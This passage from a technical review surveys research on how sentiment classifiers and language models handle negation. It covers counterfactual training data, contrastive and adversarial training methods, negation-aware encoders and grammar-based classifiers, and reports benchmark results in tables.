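Both groups found that the models detect negation, pass it through the words it applies to, and use it in the middle layers to suppress one answer and promote another. They also found that a competing preference for the original answer often outweighs this effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to separate shortcut heads that undo a correct result, whereas Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is too weak and poorly aimed. Both explanations could be true, since shortcut heads would add to the support for the original answer that the correction has to overcome.

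Neither study covered sentiment, and Zhou and colleagues tested only explicit negators such as "not" and "cannot". In a review, an equivalent failure would be for a model to lower its score for "positive" on reading "not good" but still rank "positive" first. A tester can detect this in any model that provides scores for both labels by comparing them with and without the negator.

### Training a stronger correction

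Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word. The method takes the change that negation already makes to these scores and enlarges it:

target = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

With β = 1, the target equals the model's existing scores for the negated question. The method uses the smallest β that puts some other word ahead of the original answer by a required margin. That margin is a fixed fraction of the original answer's lead on the plain question, so a larger lead requires a larger correction.

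In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 for the plain question, a lead of 4. Negating the question lowers "Madrid" by 2 to 8 and raises "Paris" by 1 to 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. If the required margin is half the original lead, "Paris" has to finish 2 points ahead. Setting β = 2 achieves this by doubling the changes, so "Madrid" falls to 10 − 4 = 6 and "Paris" rises to 6 + 2 = 8. The model then trains to reproduce these scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

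The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions. After training, it changed its answer under negation on 96.6% of new questions from that set, up from 58.1%. On the other five benchmarks, the figure rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Its average on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the rates about as much, but the model learned to repeat the same few replies. Direct Preference Optimization, another common method, made the model change nearly every answer, but fewer than half of its new answers on the training benchmark were of the right type.

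None of this shows that the training would improve a sentiment classifier, and it could do some harm. In these questions, "not" always changes the answer, but Hossain and colleagues found that in many review sentences it doesn't affect the label. A model that has learned to change its answer whenever "not" appears might call "Not for the first time, the director has made a wonderful film" negative. Anyone who tries the method on sentiment should include many such sentences in both the training and test data.

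### Is it easier to label a negated opinion?

Large language models will probably fail less often on reviews than on negated questions, for several reasons. The prompt lists the possible labels, so the model doesn't have to produce an alternative to "Madrid". People often write "not good" and "wasn't worth it", so the training data contains plenty of similar text. Most reviews also contain other clues to the writer's opinion.

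Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that six open models preserved negation almost perfectly when they translated sentences between languages. Four of those models also took the test by Yoon and colleagues, where they repeated between 47% and 71% of their correct answers after the questions were negated. This suggests that their trouble with negated questions doesn't come from a general inability to notice "not".

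Nguyen and colleagues also isolated an internal signal for negation. When Qwen3.5 9B translated English sentences without negation, adding the signal produced a negated translation 98% of the time. Subtracting it from negated sentences removed the negation 93% of the time. The signal seems to cover meaning as well as particular words. Subtracting it also reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 cases where the models had translated a Chinese negation with a word like "unwilling". This is encouraging for sentiment analysis, where "unconvincing" matters as much as "not convincing".

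A translator can keep a "not" without working out what follows from it, but a sentiment classifier has to decide whether the negation affects the opinion and whether enough praise remains for a positive label. Sentiment doesn't appear to be an especially easy case in the results from Otmakhova and colleagues. GPT-5's break rate under negation was 7% on school mathematics problems, 17% on sentiment, 23% on following instructions and 25% on spotting contradictions in dialogue.

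A direct comparison would give the same models both kinds of content in both formats:

| | Choose from given answers | Answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." True or false? | Name a city that is not the capital of Spain. |
| **Opinion** | "The soup was not good." Positive or negative? | "The soup was not good." Describe the soup in one word. |

Every item needs a version without the negator, and the score should count only items the model got right in that version. If the given answers matter more, models will do better in the left-hand column for both facts and opinions. If familiarity with negated opinions matters more, they will do better in the bottom row in both formats. The opinions should include negations that don't change the label, because otherwise a model that changes its answer at every "not" would get a perfect score.

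Two checks would show whether the failures have the same cause. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. A tester could have people confirm that sentences containing "not superb" and "not decent" are negative, then see whether models miss the negation more often in "not superb". Researchers with access to a model's internals could also subtract the negation signal while the model labels reviews. If it then labels "not good" as positive, it is using the same signal for sentiment as for translation, which makes the work on its internal mechanisms much more relevant to sentiment classifiers.

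## Training classifiers on edited text

The most direct way to fix an error found in testing is to add edited examples with correct labels to the training data. Training on edits that preserve the label, such as adverb attacks (Samanta and Mehta) or paraphrases (Iyyer and colleagues), counters over-sensitivity by teaching the classifier to keep its prediction. To counter over-stability, the added examples need edits that change the label, so that the classifier learns to change its prediction.

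### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to write counterfactual revisions, which are texts changed as little as possible to reverse their true label while staying coherent. The researchers left out the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, and each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one for each review. This left 2,440 pairs, including 1,707 for training and 488 for testing.

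Many workers inserted or replaced an adjective. Others turned a fact into a hope ("is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic"), weakened the praise ("only slightly more intriguing"), hinted at sarcasm with quotation marks, or changed the star rating. Two workers revising the same review usually changed different words, with an average overlap of 25.5%.

The table gives the percentage of test reviews that an LSTM and BERT labelled correctly.

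| Training reviews | LSTM, originals | LSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets together | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

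The paper's text gives 81.7%, but its table gives 81.5%. The LSTM trained on originals did little better than guessing on the revised reviews. Adding 1,707 revisions to its training data raised that score by 36 points, while adding ten times as many originals raised it by only 12. BERT had less to gain, perhaps because it had already learned from so much other text. On originals, BERT trained on the mixture scored only 1.7 points lower than BERT trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

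The revisions help by breaking accidental links between words and labels. A simple classifier trained on the originals treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Suppose "horror" occurs in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. Workers leave the word in place when they reverse a review's sentiment, because it names a genre rather than an opinion, so it also occurs in 60 positive revisions and 40 negative ones. In the combined data it occurs 100 times under each label and no longer predicts the label.

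Part of the improvement on revisions may come from learning the workers' habits, since BERT could tell revisions from originals 77.3% of the time. Tests on unrevised text avoid this problem. In these tests, both training sets contain about 3,400 reviews.

| Test data | LSTM, originals only | LSTM, with revisions | BERT, originals only | BERT, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
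| Twitter | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Training on the revisions helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of classifier. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found a smaller benefit on a different set of tweets, where BERT's F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85. On ordinary IMDb reviews, it fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Swapping synonyms into those reviews lowered the score of the BERT trained with revisions by 4 points and that of the BERT trained without them by 6. The BERT trained with revisions still scored lower, so label-changing revisions are not much of a defence against synonym attacks.

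### Why these revisions teach little about "not"

Training on edited reviews can teach a classifier to ignore words that matter, just as it teaches it to ignore "horror". If the workers always swap "good" for "bad" and never touch "not", then "not" also occurs equally often under both labels, and the classifier can learn to ignore it. Joshi and He (2021) analysed this problem in a simple linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. When the edits cover only a small part of what determines the label, training on them can be worse than not using them.

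Sen and colleagues compared the words changed in the IMDb revisions with word lists. They found that 75% of the revisions changed a negation, 39% a hedge, such as "might", and 98% an opinion word. At most about 2% could therefore have reversed the opinion through negation or hedging alone, so a classifier could learn to label nearly all the revisions without understanding "not".

Joshi and He tested the effect of each kind of edit on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time and measured its accuracy on different kinds of edit.

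| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on swapped words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| With inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| With swapped words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on one kind of edit raised accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the others. Training on insertions, for example, lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. The pattern was weaker in a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, while training on word swaps raised it only to 64.3%.

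Training on revised text can also teach a classifier a false rule about negation. In the inference data, workers often created a contradiction by adding "not", which strengthened an existing link between that word and contradiction. Accuracy on sentences that contained a negator but were not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. "Nothing" and "never" were among the ten words that the IMDb workers removed most often when they made a negative review positive. A sentiment classifier might similarly learn to treat "never" as a sign of a negative review and mislabel "never boring", although neither study tested this.

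*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that, for natural language inference, revised examples were no more useful than the same number of new, unedited ones, and sometimes made models worse on difficult cases. Joshi and He found that revisions helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. The results for sentiment are better, but anyone paying for revisions should still compare them with an equal number of ordinary reviews.

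### Revisions written by language models

A language model can produce more varied revisions than workers who make the smallest possible change. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Their program picks out phrases that describe the subject of a sentence, such as "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative text then writes a new sentence that must include those phrases but express the opposite opinion. In one variant, it also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original sentence. In one example, a player who had to rent a console but "can't wait to buy" the game became one who "can't recommend it".

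The next table compares RoBERTa trained on 8,173 original sentences with RoBERTa trained on the same sentences plus 2,203 revisions. Either the program (in the variant with the neutral opening) or Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote the revisions.

| Test data | No revisions | Program's revisions | Workers' revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' revisions of test reviews | 92.1 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
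| Contrast sets by Gardner and colleagues | 86.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Twitter | 77.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Yelp | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| Amazon | 90.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The program's revisions produced more than half the improvement that human revisions did on the first two tests, at a fraction of the cost. Some of the improvement may come from the larger training set. Howard and colleagues also report a gain on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but that gain is harder to trust because their GPT-2 models had been trained on the Treebank's test sentences.

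When Howard and colleagues checked a sample of these revisions, only about half had changed sentiment. Surprisingly, training on so many doubtful labels still helped, perhaps because the variety of the text made up for them. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves related text before editing, also attributes its gains on IMDb to variety, and it showed these gains even when compared with error-free human revisions.

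Newer work suggests that it helps to check the revisions. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about one feature of a product or service, such as the food in a restaurant. Trained without revisions, the classifier scored 62.8% on pairs with a reversed opinion. Revisions from a plain prompt raised this to 68.7%, and validated ones to 74.6%. Accuracy on ordinary text rose too, from 87.2% to 88.4%. In *Macro* (2026), which covers other classification tasks, revisions from a weaker method lowered accuracy. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), generated revisions made models more robust in sorting texts by topic but less robust in English inference.

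### Learning from both versions at once

Another approach keeps the revisions but changes how the classifier learns from them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, argue that ordinary training puts too much weight on the edited words because they are the easiest way to tell an original from its revision. The classifier may then give too little weight to the context and miss the meaning of "This movie is not that good."

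Their method puts each review and its revision in the same batch, the group of texts that a network processes before it updates its weights. It then minimises a combination of two losses:

loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × label loss

The label loss is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The contrastive loss makes the network give similar vectors to texts with the same label and different vectors to texts with opposite labels. For a text *i* and another text *p* with the same label, it is

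−log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *p*)/τ) / (exp(*s*(*i*, *p*)/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*(*i*, *n*)/τ)) ]

Here *s* is the similarity of two vectors, *n* runs over the texts in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. Those texts include the revision of *i* and unrelated reviews. The edited words are enough to tell *i* from its revision but not from the unrelated reviews, so the network also has to use the rest of the text.

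RoBERTa averaged 87.1% accuracy on Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and Treebank data when trained without revised reviews, 87.7% with revised reviews and ordinary training, and 89.9% with PairCFR. PairCFR's contrastive loss seems to account for most of the gain, since a competing method that used such a loss without any revised reviews reached 89.5%.

None of these sentiment tests isolates negation, but one of the inference tests does. Ordinary training on revisions lowered RoBERTa's score on that test from 52.5% to 45.8%, which fits Joshi and He's criticism, while PairCFR raised it to 55.2%. BERT's score fell from 41.0% to 35.4% with ordinary training and reached only 39.2% with PairCFR, so PairCFR doesn't reliably make up the loss.

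### Resisting synonyms at the expense of antonyms

Training a classifier to ignore synonym swaps can make it worse at noticing antonym swaps. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on an inference task with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms during training. They then tested the model with an attack that could replace any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the prediction changed. A second attack could replace only one word, with an antonym, and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

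SAFER reduced the synonym attack's success rate from about 37% to 11% but raised the antonym attack's success rate from about 57% to 63%. With RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose more, from 56% to 67%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. SAFER trains the model to give the same answer to every text within a certain distance of the original, but a text with one antonym can be closer to the original than a text with several synonyms. The synonym lists may have added to the problem, because they were drawn from words with similar vectors, and Kim found that such vectors can place "good" next to "bad".

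Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, creates a synonym version *x*ₛ and an antonym version *x*ₐ of each text *x*. It pulls the vector of *x*ₛ towards that of *x* and pushes the vector of *x*ₐ away. The version that worked best against antonyms adds this penalty to the label loss:

λ × max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*ₛ) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*ₐ))

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and *m* is the margin by which the antonym version should be farther from the original than the synonym version is. Suppose *m* = 1 and the synonym and antonym versions are 0.2 and 0.3 away. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.2. A second form of the penalty treats the two distances separately, so a developer can give each its own weight.

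These are the results for BERT on the inference task, in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Balanced, separate penalties | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
| Balanced, joint penalty | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Balanced training is the only method here that helps much against antonyms, but it loses most of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The A2T row suggests that protecting a model against synonyms doesn't have to make it more vulnerable to antonyms. A2T attacks the model during training and adds the resulting examples to the training data. It resisted synonyms better than balanced training did, and the antonym attack was no more successful than after normal training. The added vulnerability to antonyms may therefore depend on how, and how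 aggressively, a method uses synonyms. With SAFER, smaller batches made the model stronger against synonyms and weaker against antonyms.

Chen and colleagues tested tasks with pairs of sentences, not sentiment, because an antonym in one sentence usually changes how it relates to the other. They also tried adding and removing "not". Training against synonyms made the model more vulnerable to these negation edits when it had to recognise duplicate questions, but had no significant effect in the inference task. A developer who trains a sentiment classifier on synonyms should test it on negation pairs before and after that training, since these results don't predict the effect on sentiment.

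### Teaching an encoder about negation and hedging

Many classifiers are built on a text encoder, a network that turns a text into a single vector, so improving the encoder could help every classifier that uses it. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negations used "not" with the verb, words such as "no" and "never", prefixes and suffixes, and words with a negative or opposite meaning. The hedges ranged from "probably" to "it's not entirely clear".

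They then trained an encoder called MPNet with a contrastive loss, to place "I will go to school" close to "I will probably go to school" and far from "I will not go to school". The scores below are averages of several measures, and higher is better.

| Tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation (4 datasets) | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Text classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Finding relevant documents | 43.1 | 35.8 |
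| Grouping similar texts | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| All general tests (56 datasets) | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Truong and colleagues report that the gains in text classification were especially large on the sentiment datasets, but they give no separate figures for those datasets. An earlier version of MPNet, trained mostly on simple negations with "not", scored slightly higher on classification, at 70.8. Training on more varied negations helped with negation in general, but it may not have mattered for sentiment.

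The training mainly harms search and grouping, so a company that uses one encoder for both search and sentiment might need two. Large language models can also get worse at other tasks. The same data raised Llama 3 8B's average on the negation tests from 66.9 to 77.2 but lowered its score in school mathematics from 75.4 to 67.1.

Hedges pose a particular risk for sentiment classification. The list of hedging words includes "supposedly", "doubtful" and "unlikely" alongside "probably". Training the encoder to place sentences with any of these words close to the plain statement could make it treat "supposedly brilliant" as "brilliant". Anyone adapting the method should remove words like "supposedly" from the list and label them in context.

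### Composing the training set

In a good training set, neither the negator nor the opinion word should predict the label on its own. The four test sentences about a film that "impressed" or "disappointed" the writer, with and without "didn't", also work for training. "Impress", "disappoint" and "n't" each occur once under each label, so only the combination of negator and opinion word predicts the label. A classifier that only adds up word weights still can't learn this pattern.

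The training set also needs negations that don't change the opinion, as in the training method of Yoon and colleagues. It should include neutral synonyms and harmless adverbs too, to counter over-sensitivity. The labels need the same human checks as those of test pairs.

Most of the data can remain ordinary reviews. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, revisions made up only 8% of the largest training set, yet they raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 88.3% to 93.9% without lowering its accuracy on the originals. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained models on CheckList-style tests for sentiment and two other tasks. When ordinary training was followed by training on the tests alone, some models passed the tests but failed badly on normal text. Mixing in ordinary examples prevented this and improved results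 on kinds of test the models had not seen.

Since a fair test needs sentence patterns that the classifier hasn't seen, a random split isn't enough, and some kinds of edit should stay out of training altogether. Luz de Araujo and Roth leave out one kind of test at a time, train on the rest and score the model on the missing kind. They repeat this until every kind has had its turn, and then do the same with whole categories, such as all negation tests. A sentiment developer could divide the material like this:

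| Train on | Keep for testing |
|---|---|
| "The film is not good." | "I don't think the film is good." |
| "The film fails to impress." | "The film lacks charm." |
| "I had not heard of the director, but the film is wonderful." | "Not for the first time, the director has made a wonderful film." |
| "The film is barely watchable." | "The film is hardly a masterpiece." |

The developer should keep all versions of a review on the same side of the train-test split and choose settings on separate validation data. *CLINE* (2021) tried five learning rates and reported the one that did best on the contrast sets it used as the test, which makes the score look better than it should.

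The final comparison needs a second classifier, trained on the same number of reviews but with ordinary reviews in place of the edited ones. The developer should test both on ordinary reviews, new examples of the kinds of edit used in training, and the kinds left out of training. If the classifier trained on edited text is more accurate only on the kinds of edit it has seen, it has learned those sentence patterns, and the developer needs to add more kinds of edit rather than more examples of the same ones.

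## Building grammar into the classifier

A classifier trained on edited reviews may learn a few sentence patterns instead of a general rule. Grammar seems to offer that rule, because a program that identifies which words "not" applies to should handle negation in sentences unlike any in its training data. Researchers have built sentence structure into classifiers in several ways, but the gains are often small or hard to attribute to grammar, and some edits reverse an opinion without changing the grammar.

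### A label for every phrase

Socher and colleagues built the tree-based network from the 2017 contest, a recursive neural tensor network. A parser first arranges the sentence as a tree in which every branching point, or node, joins two words or phrases. The network then works upwards from the words. At each node, it combines the vectors for the two parts into one and labels the resulting phrase on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The Treebank's phrase ratings let training correct the network at each node, not only at the top.

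The same formula applies at every node:

*p* = *f*(*x*ᵀ*Vx* + *Wx*)

Here *x* is the left vector followed by the right vector, and *p* is the vector for the combined phrase. *Wx* consists of weighted sums of the numbers in *x*, while *x*ᵀ*Vx* multiplies those numbers in pairs, using the learned weights in *V*. The function *f* maps each result to a number between −1 and 1.

The multiplication solves the problem that no single weight for "not" can lower the score next to "good" and raise it next to "bad". In an invented example, each word has only three numbers: whether it negates (*n*), whether it strengthens (*i*), and its sentiment (*s*). "Not" is (1, 0, 0), "very" is (0, 1, 0), "good" is (0, 0, 1) and "bad" is (0, 0, −1). Leaving out *f*, suppose training has produced this rule for the sentiment of a phrase, where L and R stand for its left and right parts:

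*s* = *s*(L) + *s*(R) + 0.5 × *i*(L) × *s*(R) − 1.5 × *n*(L) × *s*(R)

The tree joins "very" to "good" first, then adds "not".

| Phrase | Calculation | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| very good | 0 + 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 | 1.5 |
| not very good | 0 + 1.5 − 1.5 × 1 × 1.5 | −0.75 |
| very bad | 0 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 × (−1) | −1.5 |
| not very bad | 0 − 1.5 − 1.5 × 1 × (−1.5) | 0.75 |

The real network worked best with 25 to 35 numbers per word, and it learns what they represent during training. Socher and colleagues illustrate the method with the same phrase, "not very good": "not" and "very" are neutral, "good" is positive, "very good" is very positive, and the whole phrase is negative.

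### Negation tests and the 2017 contest

Socher and colleagues compared their tensor network with simpler models on two small sets of negated sentences. In the first set, made by negating positive sentences, a model had to change its label from positive to negative. In the second, made by negating negative sentences, the model's output only had to become less negative. For example, changing "incredibly dull" to "definitely not dull" moved the tensor network's label from negative to neutral.

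| Model | Uses the tree | Positive sentences reversed | Negative sentences made less negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | no | 4 of 21 | 27.3% |
| Simple recursive network (*Wx* only) | yes | 7 of 21 | 45.5% |
| Recursive network with a matrix for each word | yes | 11 of 21 | 54.6% |
| Tensor network | yes | 15 of 21 | 81.8% |

The simple recursive network used the same kind of tree but reversed only seven sentences, so the tree alone isn't enough. How the network combines the parts matters at least as much. The comparison can't show that the tree is necessary, because it included no neural network that processes words in order without a tree. With only 21 sentences, the 95% interval for the tensor network's 71% runs from 50% to 86%.

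The network was less accurate on "but". Socher and colleagues tested it on 131 sentences in which the phrases before and after "but" had different sentiments, and counted an answer as correct only if both phrases and their combination were labelled correctly. The network was correct in 41% of cases, compared with 27% for the word-pair model.

The tensor network classified 85.4% of whole sentences correctly, only 2.3 points more than the word-pair model. A year later, Kim's convolutional network scored 2.7 points higher than the tensor network without using a parser.

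The tensor network's neutral answers explain only part of its last place on F1 in the 2017 contest. Ettinger and colleagues print the systems' answers for 14 of the contest's sentences, and the tensor network got eight wrong. Two of those eight answers were neutral, but five called a positive sentence negative. It was the only system to mislabel the original sentence praising a director who "forges moments of staggering emotional power". Ettinger and colleagues chose the 14 sentences to show interesting differences, so the proportions may not hold for the whole test.

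The contest's edits may also have been a poor match for the network's strengths, since many depended on implication or world knowledge. The parser may have built the wrong tree for some sentences. Unfamiliar vocabulary may also have been a problem, because the network started from random word vectors and learned them only from the Treebank. But Strawman also took its vocabulary from the training data, so this can't easily explain why Strawman did better. Nobody has rerun the contest with correct trees or without the neutral label, which would show how much each problem contributed.

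### Finding the negation scope first

A pipeline deals with negation before it deals with sentiment:

1. Find the negation cue, which is the word or prefix that negates.
2. Find the negation scope.
3. Mark the words in the scope, or change their sentiment scores.
4. Label the sentence.

Barnes, Velldal and Øvrelid (2020), in *Improving sentiment analysis with multi-task learning of negation*, give an example where the second step is essential. A reviewer calls a film "not so much a work of entertainment" as a "unique, well-crafted" study of grief. A program that treats everything between "not" and the next comma as negated would count "unique" against the film. A good scope detector would exclude both "unique" and "well-crafted" from the negation.

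Inaccurate negation scopes can be worse than none. When Barnes and colleagues gave an LSTM rough scopes that ran to the next punctuation mark, it did worse than the same network with no negation information. Good scope detectors are also hard to transfer. In *Neural Networks For Negation Scope Detection*, Fancellu, Lopez and Webber (2016) complained that researchers had tested most detectors only on the kind of text they were trained on. Using only word vectors, their simple neural network matched earlier, heavily engineered detectors, so finding the scope may not require a parser.

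Some pipelines use a full parse and hand-written rules for the remaining steps. In *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) tested one on hotel reviews with three possible labels. It labelled 70.5% of the English reviews and 79.0% of the Spanish ones correctly, while a transformer fine-tuned on similar reviews scored 90.6% and 92.5%.

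### Learning negation and sentiment together

Joint training avoids passing a wrongly marked negation scope from one program to the next. In Barnes and colleagues' network, a lower LSTM learns to mark negation cues and scopes. An upper LSTM labels the sentiment using the lower one's internal vectors rather than its final decisions. Training alternates between the two tasks, so the lower LSTM learns from both.

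The negation examples came from either product reviews (800 sentences) or Sherlock Holmes stories (3,640 sentences, 848 of them negated). The next table gives sentiment accuracy, averaged over five runs. All the networks had the same number of adjustable weights.

| Sentiment data | No negation training | With product reviews | With Holmes stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, two labels | 84.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
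| Treebank, five labels | 46.5 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Tweets, two labels | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| Tweets, three labels | 67.3 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

Joint training helped in six of the eight comparisons, but the largest gain was 1.5 points. BERT, which had no negation training, did better than any of these networks.

Most of the gain came from sentences without negation. On the two-label Treebank, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the 319 sentences with a negator (about seven more correct answers) and by 1.3 points on the 1,502 without one (about 20 more). With five labels, accuracy on negated sentences fell by 0.4 points. Barnes and colleagues suggest that learning about negation also helps with sentences that have none, because the network can judge an opinion word correctly even if the word appears only in negated phrases in the training data.

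A more accurate scope detector didn't produce better sentiment labels either. When Barnes and colleagues trained the lower LSTM on negation alone, it found the words in a scope with an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.75 after joint training. But starting the sentiment classifier from the more accurate detector helped less than joint training did.

Training on the Treebank's separately labelled phrases improved accuracy more than training on the negation data did, although adding the negation data still helped slightly. This network doesn't use a tree, so the tensor network's negation results may be partly due to the phrase labels it was trained on.

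*Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification* (2020) applied joint training to opinions about a particular target, such as a restaurant's service. This improved results on specially written negated and speculative sentences, but overall performance on them remained poor.

### Adding grammar to transformers

Transformers already learn a good deal of grammar from ordinary text, so a parser may have little to add. Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?* by giving BERT extra layers that pass information along the links of a parse tree. On one benchmark for working out who did what to whom in a sentence, handmade parses raised the F1 score from 87.5 to 91.0. With automatic parses, the improvement was marginal or disappeared.

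Sachan and colleagues conclude that automatic parses mostly repeat what BERT has already learned. They didn't test sentiment, but the result is discouraging for review classifiers, which would have to rely on automatic parses because parsing every incoming review by hand is impractical.

Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez trained XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to classify sentiment with and without grammar. They used a parser only to prepare the training data. Their simpler method also trains the model to predict the grammatical links between words. The other, a contrastive method, trains it to give similar vectors to words with the same grammatical role and to words from reviews with the same sentiment. Both methods discard the grammar components after training, so the finished classifiers are almost the same size and speed as the one trained without grammar.

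The table gives F1 for eight of the 11 datasets, using the way of encoding the parse that worked best overall.

| Dataset | Training texts | No grammar | Predicting links | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University reviews, English | 681 | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.595 |
| Hotels, Basque | 899 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.789 |
| Hotels, Catalan | 1,002 | 0.642 | 0.707 | 0.726 |
| News, English | 1,248 | 0.723 | 0.590 | 0.684 |
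| Hotels, Spanish | 1,252 | 0.687 | 0.770 | 0.807 |
| Hotels, English | 1,400 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.804 |
| Mixed reviews, Norwegian | 4,321 | 0.552 | 0.606 | 0.630 |
| Amazon, English | 200,000 | 0.664 | 0.659 | 0.666 |

Grammar seems to help most when there is little training data, but a large gain in F1 can come from only a few reviews, because this version of F1 gives each label equal weight, however rare it is. On the Spanish hotel reviews, the contrastive method raised F1 from 0.687 to 0.807 but accuracy only from 92.5% to 93.6%, a difference of about four reviews out of 362. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez also trained each model from only one random starting point, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

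It is also unclear whether grammar caused the contrastive method's gains, because the method groups words by the sentiment of their reviews as well as by grammar. No experiment tested the sentiment grouping without the grammar grouping. Predicting links is a cleaner test of grammar, and it beat the ordinary model on only six of the 11 datasets.

The contrastive method did teach the model grammar. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez trained a simple program to identify each word's role from the model's internal vectors. The program succeeded on 8% of negators in English hotel reviews with the ordinary model and 98% with the contrastive one. But the ordinary model labelled 90.6% of those reviews correctly, so a classifier can score well even when this information is not easy to extract.

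None of these experiments compares transformers with and without grammar on sentence pairs that differ only by a negator, so the average scores can't show whether grammar makes a transformer more robust to such edits.

### Edits that grammar can't explain

Even a perfect negation detector would depend on a usable parse, which is often unavailable for informal text. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* includes a tweet that begins "#imtiredof this SNOW". A parser that treats the hashtag as one unknown word won't find "tired", the word that expresses the opinion. The tweet comes from a collection of shared errors that contains 180 sentences with hashtags or non-standard spelling. In about a third of these, a hashtag clearly gives the opinion of the whole sentence. Parsers can fail on more conventional text too. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework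 for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) describes a method that cuts parse trees into parts around the thing being reviewed, and reports that some of the parts are not meaningful.

A correct parse tree may still leave the sentiment undecided. In both "too dumb to make the grade" and "dumb enough to make the grade", an adverb modifies "dumb" and "to make the grade" completes the phrase, but the first means that the film fails and the second that it succeeds. "Too good to miss" and "too good to be true" are even more alike in structure, yet the first is praise and the second expresses suspicion. With or without a tree, the classifier has to learn what each combination of words implies.

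Scare quotes don't change the grammar, so "Russell is terrific" keeps the same parse tree with sarcastic quotation marks around "terrific". Faint praise such as "I think it's a film" is grammatically ordinary and contains no negator.

Attackers can use grammar too. Yi and Huang (2024), in *IAE*, used a parser to find the adjective that evaluates a noun in a negative Chinese review, then replaced it with a suitable compliment. In one example, a "terrible goalkeeper" who lets in six goals becomes a "talented goalkeeper" who does the same. The edited sentence has the same structure and is still a complaint. Yi and Huang report that such edits made several neural classifiers much less accurate but had little or no effect on people's judgements.

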